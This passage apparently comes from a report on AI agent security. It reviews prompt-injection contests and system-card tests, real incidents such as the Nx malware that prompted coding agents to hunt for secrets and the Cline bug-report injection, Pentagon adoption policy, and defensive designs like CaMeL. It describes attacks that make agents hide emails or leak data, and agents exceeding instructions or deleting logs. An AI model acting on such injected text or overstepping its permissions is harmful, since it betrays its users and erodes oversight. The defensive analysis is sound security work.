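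On some of the tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A company that tests its product only with automated attacks could therefore miss attacks that people would find.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests let them see the detector's suspicion score for each attempt, so a casual criminal would do worse. The researchers still think detectors are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. But as with defences for image classifiers, a defence that passed its inventors' tests could still be easy to break.

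### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, has run two large contests with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800 and tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and repeatedly against each of the 22 models.

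Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action (36.8% compared with 4.2%). A session could include several attempts, and about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded.

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting prompt injection. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve by as much. A company therefore cannot count on its next model upgrade to reduce the risk.

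The second contest covered only attacks through outside data, and the agent also had to hide what it had done. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

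In this contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The rates were lower than in the first contest, but the tasks, the models and the definition of success all differed, so the difference does not measure progress.

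For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. When the contest ended, the contestants had not run out of attacks that worked.

Attacks also transferred between models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One attack template told the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues think this points to a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, which switching suppliers would not fix.

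They describe their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Contestants could see the conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually knows neither.

### Results for recent models

AI developers now report injection tests in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks through the chat, but higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. The first Gray Swan contest had shown the same pattern.

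Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on realistic injections from an automated attacker to teach it to keep to the user's original request. SecurityWeek reports that this reduced the success rate of one adaptive email attack from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

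These attacks were a fixed list, like those that had made the 12 defences look strong. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack coding agents. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.68% succeeded against Opus 5, the model that Cherny had praised. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. The success rate therefore depended at least as much on the attacker as on the model.

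The stronger program succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's products also scan incoming material for injections before the model acts on it. With scanning on, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the program still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well, because Gray Swan had trained the program on the same 40 scenarios.

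All of Fable 5.1's failures in this test occurred because an unrelated safety filter passed requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses the filter to stop people from using the model for hacking, and it flagged about 64% of the requests as risky. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted every attack in them. Customers would still have suffered from the older model's mistakes, because the product they buy includes both models.

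Because results differ so much between tests, people can read the same system card in opposite ways. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for presenting those models, released in June, as better than the evidence showed. It said that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to earlier models in such tests, with the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both statements can be true, because a model may improve on one test and get worse on another. Fable 5.1 has Anthropic's best result on the fixed list, but the original Shade program succeeded against it in 9.26% of attempts, compared with 0.3% against the smaller Sonnet 5.

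Resistance to any given attack is nevertheless improving, sometimes quickly. In February 2026, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, according to VentureBeat. In a similar test that September, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Attackers are improving too, as the second version of Shade showed, and Anthropic will use that version as its main coding test from now on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses a new round of injection tests.

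### Why a low success rate can mislead

A success rate of 1% sounds safe, but attackers can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per try, that chance is 39.4%. To keep the attacker's chance below 1%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per try to about one in 50,000.

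Real attempts are not independent. In the February test of Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have given the attacker a 79% chance of at least one success, but the success rate reached only 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Probably the attacker succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and kept failing in others, however many attempts were made. The formula therefore overstates the danger from someone who keeps repeating an attack that does not suit the target.

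It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who finds a text that works can use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 reflects how long people had to search for an attack, not how well the attack works once found.

David C advises organisations to watch for failed actions by their AI agents, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. But an attacker can open an account with the same commercial model, practise on it and send the victim only the wording that worked. This practice is less useful if the victim's product has extra protections that the attacker cannot copy.

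An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim, as Anthropic points out. If the email works half the time and all thousand owners ask a vulnerable agent to summarise their mail, about 500 of them would be compromised, even if the attacker had made hundreds of failed attempts before finding a text that worked.

A single percentage is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent. A more useful measure is the number of tasks in which a persistent attacker succeeds at least once with all the product's protections switched on. For Fable 5.1 in September, that was 36 of 40 coding tasks when the stronger Shade program attacked, 2 of 14 tasks operating a computer through its screen, and none of 110 browser tasks. The browser test was easier to pass because it used attacks written for an older model.

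### What attackers have done so far

Most of the well-known attacks on agents are researchers' demonstrations. Tech Times cites EchoLeak as evidence that the danger is not theoretical. The attack was possible, but researchers reported the flaw before anyone is known to have lost data, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four more demonstrations from about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for the user to click before starting certain tasks but didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could fake one. The flaw was a missing check in ordinary code, which a programmer can add, rather than a prompt injection.

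Real attackers have also targeted agents, mainly the ones programmers use. In July 2025 somebody inserted an instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the inserted code had stopped it from running and that no customers were harmed.

The following month, criminals published altered versions of Nx, a popular programming tool. Their malware looked for AI coding agents on each victim's computer and prompted them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, counted 2,349 stolen passwords and keys, some of which the malware collected without an agent's help. The criminals were already running programs on the victims' machines, so they could use the agents to search quickly without having to hide instructions in a document.

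An incident in February 2026 was closer to what researchers had warned about. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used a language model to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could put instructions for the model in a report's title and go on to steal the keys used to publish Cline. Eight days after he published his findings, someone used a stolen key to release an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed a second AI agent. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours. The second agent was a legitimate program, so the damage was small, but the intruder could have installed malware instead.

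A much larger theft involved an AI product but no prompt injection. In August 2025 attackers stole the access tokens that Drift, a sales chatbot, used to connect to its customers' other systems. They copied data with the tokens, and Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. As Schneier had expected of attacks on machine learning, the thieves targeted the ordinary software around the model instead of the model itself. The chatbot made the theft worse because so many companies had given it access to their records.

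Researchers' demonstrations usually show an assistant leaking one person's email or misusing the devices in their home. The criminals behind the Nx and Drift thefts instead wanted credentials, which they could use or sell. They combined AI with familiar methods such as altered software packages and stolen tokens, and prompt injection was at most one step in a longer attack. The harm therefore depended heavily on what the agent or its maker had access to.

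Overall figures for AI attacks are weak evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds. Tech Times reports that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in a year, and that an AI agent broke into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries with no human operator. It cautions that both are security vendors' findings. Both figures cover attacks carried out with AI, rather than attacks that trick someone else's AI agent. Amazon, which reported the firewall attacks, also attributed them to a human operator with limited skills who used commercial AI tools against firewalls with weak passwords.

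The same article's headline, that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document, is also misleading. The figure comes from a rating, hosted by the AI security vendor Adversa, that scored 100 agents on their exposure, the damage they could do and their protections. The 11% is the share of agents that had high exposure and strong protections to match, not the share that survived an attack.

Criminals seem increasingly interested in indirect prompt injection. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to use it against AI agents.

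There have probably been more successful attacks than the public record shows, because a good injection leaves the victim with little to report. Users tend to read an agent's final answer and skip the long log of what it did. If an injection made an assistant leave a deadline notice out of the morning summary, the user would find the message in the inbox, already marked as read, and might well assume they had opened it and forgotten.

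## 2025 and 2026: who deployed AI, who held back, and their arguments

In January 2026 the US Defense Department told its staff to build AI into all their work. Prompt injection had then been publicly known for more than three years. In May the NSA, which is part of the department, and five other agencies advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks. Organisations choosing between these positions had little evidence about how often attacks on real products succeed.

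The stakes depend more on the use than on the organisation. An electricity company belongs to a high-stakes sector, but using AI to sort its junk mail is low-stakes because someone can retrieve a lost message from the spam folder. Letting an agent switch parts of the grid off and on would be far riskier.

### How many organisations check AI tools first

The World Economic Forum surveys executives and security specialists every year. In its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. In *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% had such a process, made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once.

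That is a large improvement in a year, but organisations only had to say whether they had “a process in place”, and a process can fail, as Equifax's process for urgent patches did in 2017. The answers also don't show how many tools organisations rejected. An honest assessor would have to report prompt injection as a weakness of every product in which a language model reads outside text, so a company that assesses such a product and then buys it has accepted the risk.

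The 2026 survey drew on 804 executives, academics and public-sector security leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine. These respondents probably think about security more than most managers do, so the share among all organisations is likely lower than 64%.

In the 2026 survey, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of the previous year. Respondents' main concern about generative AI had also shifted since 2025, from more capable attackers to data leaks. The share choosing data leaks rose from 22% to 34%, while the share choosing attackers' capabilities fell from 47% to 29%.

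Meanwhile 77% of the organisations were using AI for cybersecurity. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% were defending themselves with AI but had no process for checking whether AI tools were secure. The most common uses were catching phishing emails (52%) and spotting intrusions or other anomalies (46%). Among energy companies that used AI for security, 69% used it to detect intrusions. An attacker who fools such a detector can hide from it, but can't use it to turn off the power unless it also controls equipment.

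### Flagged models that developers use anyway

Many developers build products from models made by strangers, which they often download from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. Some of the files use an old format called pickle, which can hold program code as well as a model's parameters. The code runs when somebody loads the file, so a developer who opens a model can end up running a program that a stranger wrote.

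In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged by January 2026, for this problem or for others such as hidden back doors. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On Hugging Face itself, 1,239 web applications referred to at least one flagged model.

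Many of these references carry little danger. The model that appeared most often is a dummy that programmers use to test their software. The most widely used model apart from test models judges the sentiment of a text. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications, and other developers had adapted it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a newer file format that holds no code.

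Nguyen and colleagues then excluded test files and looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 files of Python, the main language for machine learning. None of the patterns included verifying where a model came from or removing unsafe content. Some programmers had deliberately turned on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

None of this shows that anyone was attacked. Some programmers may have written their code before the warning appeared, and public code includes student exercises and abandoned experiments. Nobody can say whether 5,040 is a large share without a count of the projects that use unflagged models. But unlike the buyer of an agent, these developers can't argue that no remedy exists, because a safer format is freely available for the pickle problem. Much of this risk therefore comes from ordinary neglect, as with the dentist's unpatched booking program.

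### Bans, limits and reasons for not using AI

Concern about data leaks prompted some of the best-known bans on AI tools in 2023 and 2024. Samsung barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar services in May 2023, after it found that employees had uploaded confidential source code. The US Space Force paused use of online AI tools that September. In March 2024 the House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot because its security office feared that the assistant would send House data to unapproved cloud services.

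Neither government body kept its ban for long. The House announced in September 2025 that it would start giving Copilot to its staff. The Space Force has since made GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, its preferred AI system (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Suppliers could meet the original objection by offering versions that keep a customer's data on approved computers. These versions do not stop a model from obeying a malicious email, but the bans were not meant to address that risk.

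The most prominent exclusion of 2026 arose from a contract dispute and had little to do with a flaw in the product. The Pentagon had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department then designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge called the government's actions “illegal and baseless”. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This concern is about the supplier's power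 over the model, so it would apply equally to a model that no outsider could hack.

Organisations have mostly limited what AI agents may do instead of banning them. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported that firms were restricting agents' autonomy for fear of rogue agents. A rogue agent here is one that exceeds its instructions without any attacker being involved. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) described the same response at American banks, citing unnamed people in banking and the industry. Tighter limits also help against attackers, since an agent that can't move money won't do so by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

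Surveys suggest that security is seldom the main reason businesses don't use AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), a paper by Census Bureau economists and their colleagues, found that American non-users most often said AI did not apply to their business. The survey ended in February 2024, before companies sold agents widely, so the answers may have changed since. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, the most common obstacles to using AI for cybersecurity were a lack of knowledge or skills (54%), the need for human oversight (41%) and uncertainty about the risk (39%). Security doubts therefore hold back many organisations, though fewer than a lack of skills does.

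### The Pentagon's argument for speed

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took the opposite view. In a memo issued on 9 January, he wrote that “the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment” (Department of War, 2026). He told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

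He also ordered staff to eliminate “blockers”, including authorisations to operate, testing and certification. Staff could comply either by dropping these checks or by completing them faster. One step he named was for one part of the department to accept another's authorisation, which saves repeated work without necessarily lowering the standard. But he also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

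An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and secure if an attacker can't turn it to other purposes. A system can be one without the other. An aligned assistant may still forward secret files if it mistakes a line in an attacker's email for its user's instruction, and a badly aligned model on a computer with no network connection may be almost impossible for an outsider to attack. The two properties overlap, since a model that always recognised whose instructions to follow would also resist prompt injection.

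The distinction matters for Hegseth's comparison. A commander who accepts imperfect alignment accepts that the system will sometimes go wrong by itself, and experience may show roughly how often. An enemy who knows of a security flaw can wait to exploit it until a failure would do the most damage. Hegseth did ask for “rapid and secure” development of office agents, but his sentence weighing the risks does not mention attackers.

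Two former Pentagon officials had made a more careful case for speed five months earlier. One of them, Radha Plumb, had run the department's AI office. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that the United States and China are competing more over who puts AI to use than over who invents it. They complained that the Pentagon ran impressive trials and then failed to expand them, sometimes because of worries about military AI.

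Their examples show what an organisation can lose by delaying. AI could draft contracts in hours instead of weeks, and it already predicts maintenance problems for some Air Force aircraft. The Pentagon had also built a system to help military operations centres combine large amounts of data. Operators worked on it directly with engineers, who had a usable version in 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. If the department had waited for a finished product, it would have learned much less about what its operators needed. This is close to Gans's argument for learning through use.

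Plumb and Horowitz argue that the Pentagon can move both quickly and responsibly because it already has safeguards, including human oversight and rules on who is accountable. This makes their argument sounder than Hegseth's, but also conditional on those safeguards. If the new board waives the tests that support them, the department loses part of the reason to think that speed is safe.

Abou-Elias and Hartung argue in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the memo measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by whether it is reliable. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of “mission impact”, but none of the measures he listed would show whether a system withstands attack. A unit that deployed a fragile agent in a week would score better on speed than one that first spent a month testing the agent’s security.

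They also point to earlier technologies that disappointed. American generals expected electronic sensors to transform the war in Vietnam, but the Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures. In the 1991 Gulf War, manufacturers and officials claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors later found that the air force had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. The Vietnam case is more relevant to AI security because the sensors' weakness mattered only once an opponent had looked for it.

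The Pentagon gives competition with China as its main reason for deploying AI quickly, but China is also among the most likely attackers of the systems it deploys. An army gains little from fielding an AI agent a year before its rival if the rival can control that agent. Competition is therefore a strong argument for deploying systems that are hard to attack or easy to do without, and a weaker one for deploying systems that commanders will depend on in a war.

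Many specialists regard the race itself as a danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning so that they could revise their answers. Competition that pushes companies or states to release unsafe systems ranked among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations carried on as usual, and a chance below 10% if they took practical precautions. These figures summarise opinions, not measured frequencies, but the gap between them suggests that the experts thought competition and precautions could coexist, as Plumb and Horowitz would.

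### What the Pentagon has deployed so far

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were using it, compared with 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Another official dated the 80,000 figure to the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier, so the growth may have been slightly more gradual than Michael implied. By the end of August, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

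The total of 1.7 million includes anyone who has tried the site. Harper reports an estimate that about 500,000 people, or one in six, use generative AI nearly every day. Two days after that estimate, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than the 1.7 million total. Either the total was out of date or the officials were counting different things. Adoption has been extremely fast on any of these figures.

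Most of the uses officials describe are low-stakes office work, such as filling in travel forms and drafting documents. But the models are approved to handle sensitive unclassified information, and staff have connected them to a great deal of it. Staff had created 100,000 agents by April and hundreds of thousands by late June, according to the Department of War. Together, these uses can create a collection of data whose theft could do serious harm, like the office records stolen from OPM.

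The department also plans uses that are high-stakes from the start. It intends to put the leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. One project in Hegseth's memo would develop agents for tasks from campaign planning to “kill chain execution”, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Army Cyber Command has “mapped out” a team of agents to defend networks, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

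Security checks have still caused delays. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Staff could first use it on 31 August, 203 days later, after what Tucker describes as months of security testing (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The delay did not strictly break the 30-day rule, which covers new models from suppliers that are already connected, and a first approval takes longest. But it shows that the department's testers could still hold up a product the leadership wanted, even one meant for unclassified paperwork.

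Critics worry that the checks will not keep up with the number of users. In September, Michael Aaron Cody argued in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that adopting commercial AI was eroding discipline. Graham reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, answered calls to slow AI development by saying that “unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach”. Stanley's main worry about AI going into everything is that there will not be enough computing power to run it.

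### The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for “low-risk and non-sensitive tasks” and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks that have little value.

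Their main argument is that one small failure can do a lot of harm. In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews these permissions. Other agents come to rely on the agent's decisions. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The company's records show a trusted agent doing its normal job, so nobody notices for some time.

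In another scenario, an agent installs software updates and has permission to alter files throughout the company. Somebody outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and cleaning up the logs destroys the evidence an investigator would need. A human technician would probably have asked why. The agencies note that rules written for human staff don't always transfer to agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are still immature.

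One objection to the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is that it comes too late. The agencies themselves say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they explain how to secure them, which would hardly be necessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks. Taken literally, the advice would also rule out much of GenAI.mil, because handling sensitive unclassified data is a sensitive task.

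A deeper objection is that avoiding agents is also risky, because a defender who refuses to use them may be too slow to stop an attacker who does. The World Economic Forum quotes Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, who says defenders must use every tool they have, including agents. IBM sells such tools, but his argument holds wherever speed decides the outcome. It supports using agents to find intruders more clearly than letting them act without approval, since a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital's systems.

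In an article for the NCSC, one of the six agencies, David C had already proposed a slightly different test, whether the organisation can tolerate the remaining risk. This test is based on the worst outcome, whereas the joint advice is based on the type of task. A hospital could pass the NCSC's test with a model that reads sensitive notes and suggests questions for a doctor, provided the model can't send data anywhere and the doctor doesn't rely on it. The joint advice would discourage the same use if an agent read the notes.

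Applied to four military uses, the three positions would come out roughly like this:

| Use | Hegseth's memo | Joint advice of the six agencies | NCSC's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fills in travel forms | Deploy quickly | Acceptable if the data is not sensitive | Acceptable if staff can correct a bad form |
| Agent reports suspected intruders on a network | Deploy quickly | Advises against | Acceptable if the unit has other ways to find intruders |
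| Agent can disconnect parts of that network | Deploy quickly | Advises against | Acceptable only if the unit could cope with a wrongful disconnection |
| Agent helps to choose targets | Develop quickly | Advises against | Unsuitable unless people would reliably catch a false target |

The NCSC's test is the most precise of the three but the easiest to abuse. It depends on what an organisation can tolerate, and managers may easily tolerate losses that fall on somebody else, as OPM's managers did with weak logins. Managers also have to know the worst outcome, which is hard to predict when an agent has access to many systems. The six agencies' rule is cruder, but it doesn't depend on an estimate that nobody can check.

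### Whether insecurity will slow high-stakes adoption

This disagreement matters less if organisations are careful enough by themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because testers can't foresee every situation in which a complex model will have to work. Organisations will therefore need time to gain confidence in it, and regulators will require some of that time. Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of the defences for image classifiers and language models, has made a similar prediction about security: if anyone who can send an email may be able to take over an agent, companies will hesitate to give it work where a takeover would be disastrous.

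This would explain why prompt injection attacks have done so little damage. The vulnerable systems would mostly be in places where attackers have little to gain, and they would stay there until someone made them more secure.

Epic, which makes medical records software, sold American hospitals a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that AI can fail unexpectedly in a real hospital, which is a good reason for caution. But hundreds of hospitals had installed the program before those researchers published their results.

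The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly fits the prediction. The banks Reuters describes are restricting their agents, and the energy companies in the World Economic Forum's survey mainly use AI to look for intruders. The Pentagon's enormous numbers come largely from office work, where the prediction allows AI to spread quickly. The public information on combat and network defence is mostly about plans, and a team of agents the Army has "mapped out" may not be working yet.

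Other evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The six agencies say that agents already support “mission-critical capabilities”. They are better placed than most to know, although they give no figures. The Pentagon's leaders have also decided that caution is the greater risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so the Pentagon's haste does not contradict them, but their prediction therefore gives no reassurance about one of the settings where a successful attack could do the most harm.

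It is also unclear whether poor security is the reason some adoption has been slow. The organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey complained more about skills than about risk, Stanley is short of computing power, and a dispute over contract terms kept Claude off GenAI.mil. These obstacles will shrink as companies train staff and build data centres, whether or not anybody solves prompt injection. A forecast that assumes they will protect hospitals and power grids could suddenly prove wrong.

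Caution also works best when somebody has to make a decision, but agents can gain dangerous powers without anyone deciding to grant them. The company in the six agencies' scenario might have given software control of its spending in small steps. It could have started with an agent that drafted purchase orders, then let the agent approve the small ones because staff always approved them anyway, then raised the limit during a busy month. Each step would have looked low-risk to the manager who took it.

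## Managing the security risk of learning systems in high-stakes settings

The managers who kept expanding the purchasing agent's powers could have asked at each step what would happen if somebody fooled the model. Nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely, and attackers can keep trying. When the stakes are high, an organisation should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and build the rest of the system so that a successful attack does little harm.

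In Lohn's example of an altered stop sign, the stickers would send a car through the junction at speed if it relied on its vision model alone. They cause a crash only if every other check fails too, including the lasers, the rules about junctions and any system that detects other cars stopping.

These checks help only if the same trick doesn't defeat them. A second vision model might well misread the sign too, because pictures altered to fool one model often fool others. The stickers don't affect a laser, which measures distances rather than reading signs. For the same reason, the backup for a language model should usually be a different kind of system. Lohn warns that attackers may still defeat several components, or find one that everything else depends on.

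### A hospital agent

Suppose a hospital receives 400 emails a day from patients, family doctors and insurers, and its clerks spend five minutes on each. A supplier offers an agent that reads the emails, looks up patients' records and sends replies. In the simplest design, one language model does all three jobs.

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who fools the model can use its tools directly. The hospital can therefore ask what a stranger could do with each one:

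| Tool | What a stranger could do with it | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Learn who is ill, or hide an urgent message | A model reads one email at a time, and staff can still see every email |
| Search patient records | Copy any record | Ordinary code looks up one record at a time |
| Send messages | Email records to anyone, or tell a patient to stop taking a drug | Ordinary code sends standard messages to the contact details on the patient's record |

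An attacker can steal records by email only if the model has all three tools: one to receive the malicious instruction, one to find the records and one to send them out. Removing any one of them prevents this theft. An attacker needs only the first tool to hide an urgent message, so that attack requires a separate defence.

David C also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its access should drop to what that person has. A member of the public can't search the hospital's records, so a model reading that person's email shouldn't be able to either. Senders can forge their addresses, so the hospital should treat ordinary email as coming from a stranger. If the model reads a stranger's email alongside a doctor's instructions, it should have only the stranger's access, because the stranger's text could change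 how it carries out the instructions.

In the safer design, a model with no tools reads each email and fills in a form with four fields:

- type of request (book, move, cancel or other)
- patient number
- preferred date
- urgent (yes or no)

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar form for a medical chatbot. It argues that a summary with no free text cannot carry an injected instruction. If the hospital added a "comments" field, an attacker could use it to pass instructions to any model that read the form later.

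Ordinary code then checks that the patient number exists and that the clinic is open on that date, and texts the phone number on the patient's record to ask the patient to confirm. An attacker who completely fools the reading model controls what goes into the form's four fields but can't add a fifth. A false request to cancel Mrs Shah's scan produces a text asking her whether she wants to cancel it. The attacker could have done as much by sending a clerk a convincing false email.

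A model that sorts patients' emails could mark one about chest pain as routine, either by mistake or because someone fooled it. As a backup, ordinary code can search every email for a list of alarming words and send any match to a nurse. This check is crude, but instructions addressed to the model don't affect it.

A person should approve each message that would send medical records to an address outside the hospital, because staff can't recall the records once they are sent. The code can change appointments without asking staff, because they can undo those changes.

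The hospital also has to log what the system does, test it and be able to work without it. The log should include failed actions as well as successful ones. Testers should attack the complete product before launch and again whenever the supplier changes the model. Handling 400 emails a day by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 33 hours of work, which requires roughly five clerks. If the hospital has kept only two, they won't be able to handle all the emails when the system is off.

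### How CaMeL separates planning from outside text

A form works for short, predictable requests. It is less useful when a doctor asks the agent to send Ward 4 a summary of a referral letter, because the letter's contents won't fit into four fields.

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a design for such tasks in 2025, called CaMeL. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. The first, the privileged model, sees the doctor's request and a description of the available tools, but never the letter. It writes a short program:

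```
letter  = find_email("latest referral, Elm Road surgery")
summary = reader("Summarise this letter", letter)
send_message("Ward 4", summary)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. On the second line, it passes the letter to the quarantined model, which can process text but has no tools. If the letter contains an instruction to email every patient's record to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can't send anything. The instruction also can't add a step, because the program already fixes which tools run and in what order, and the privileged model never receives the instruction.

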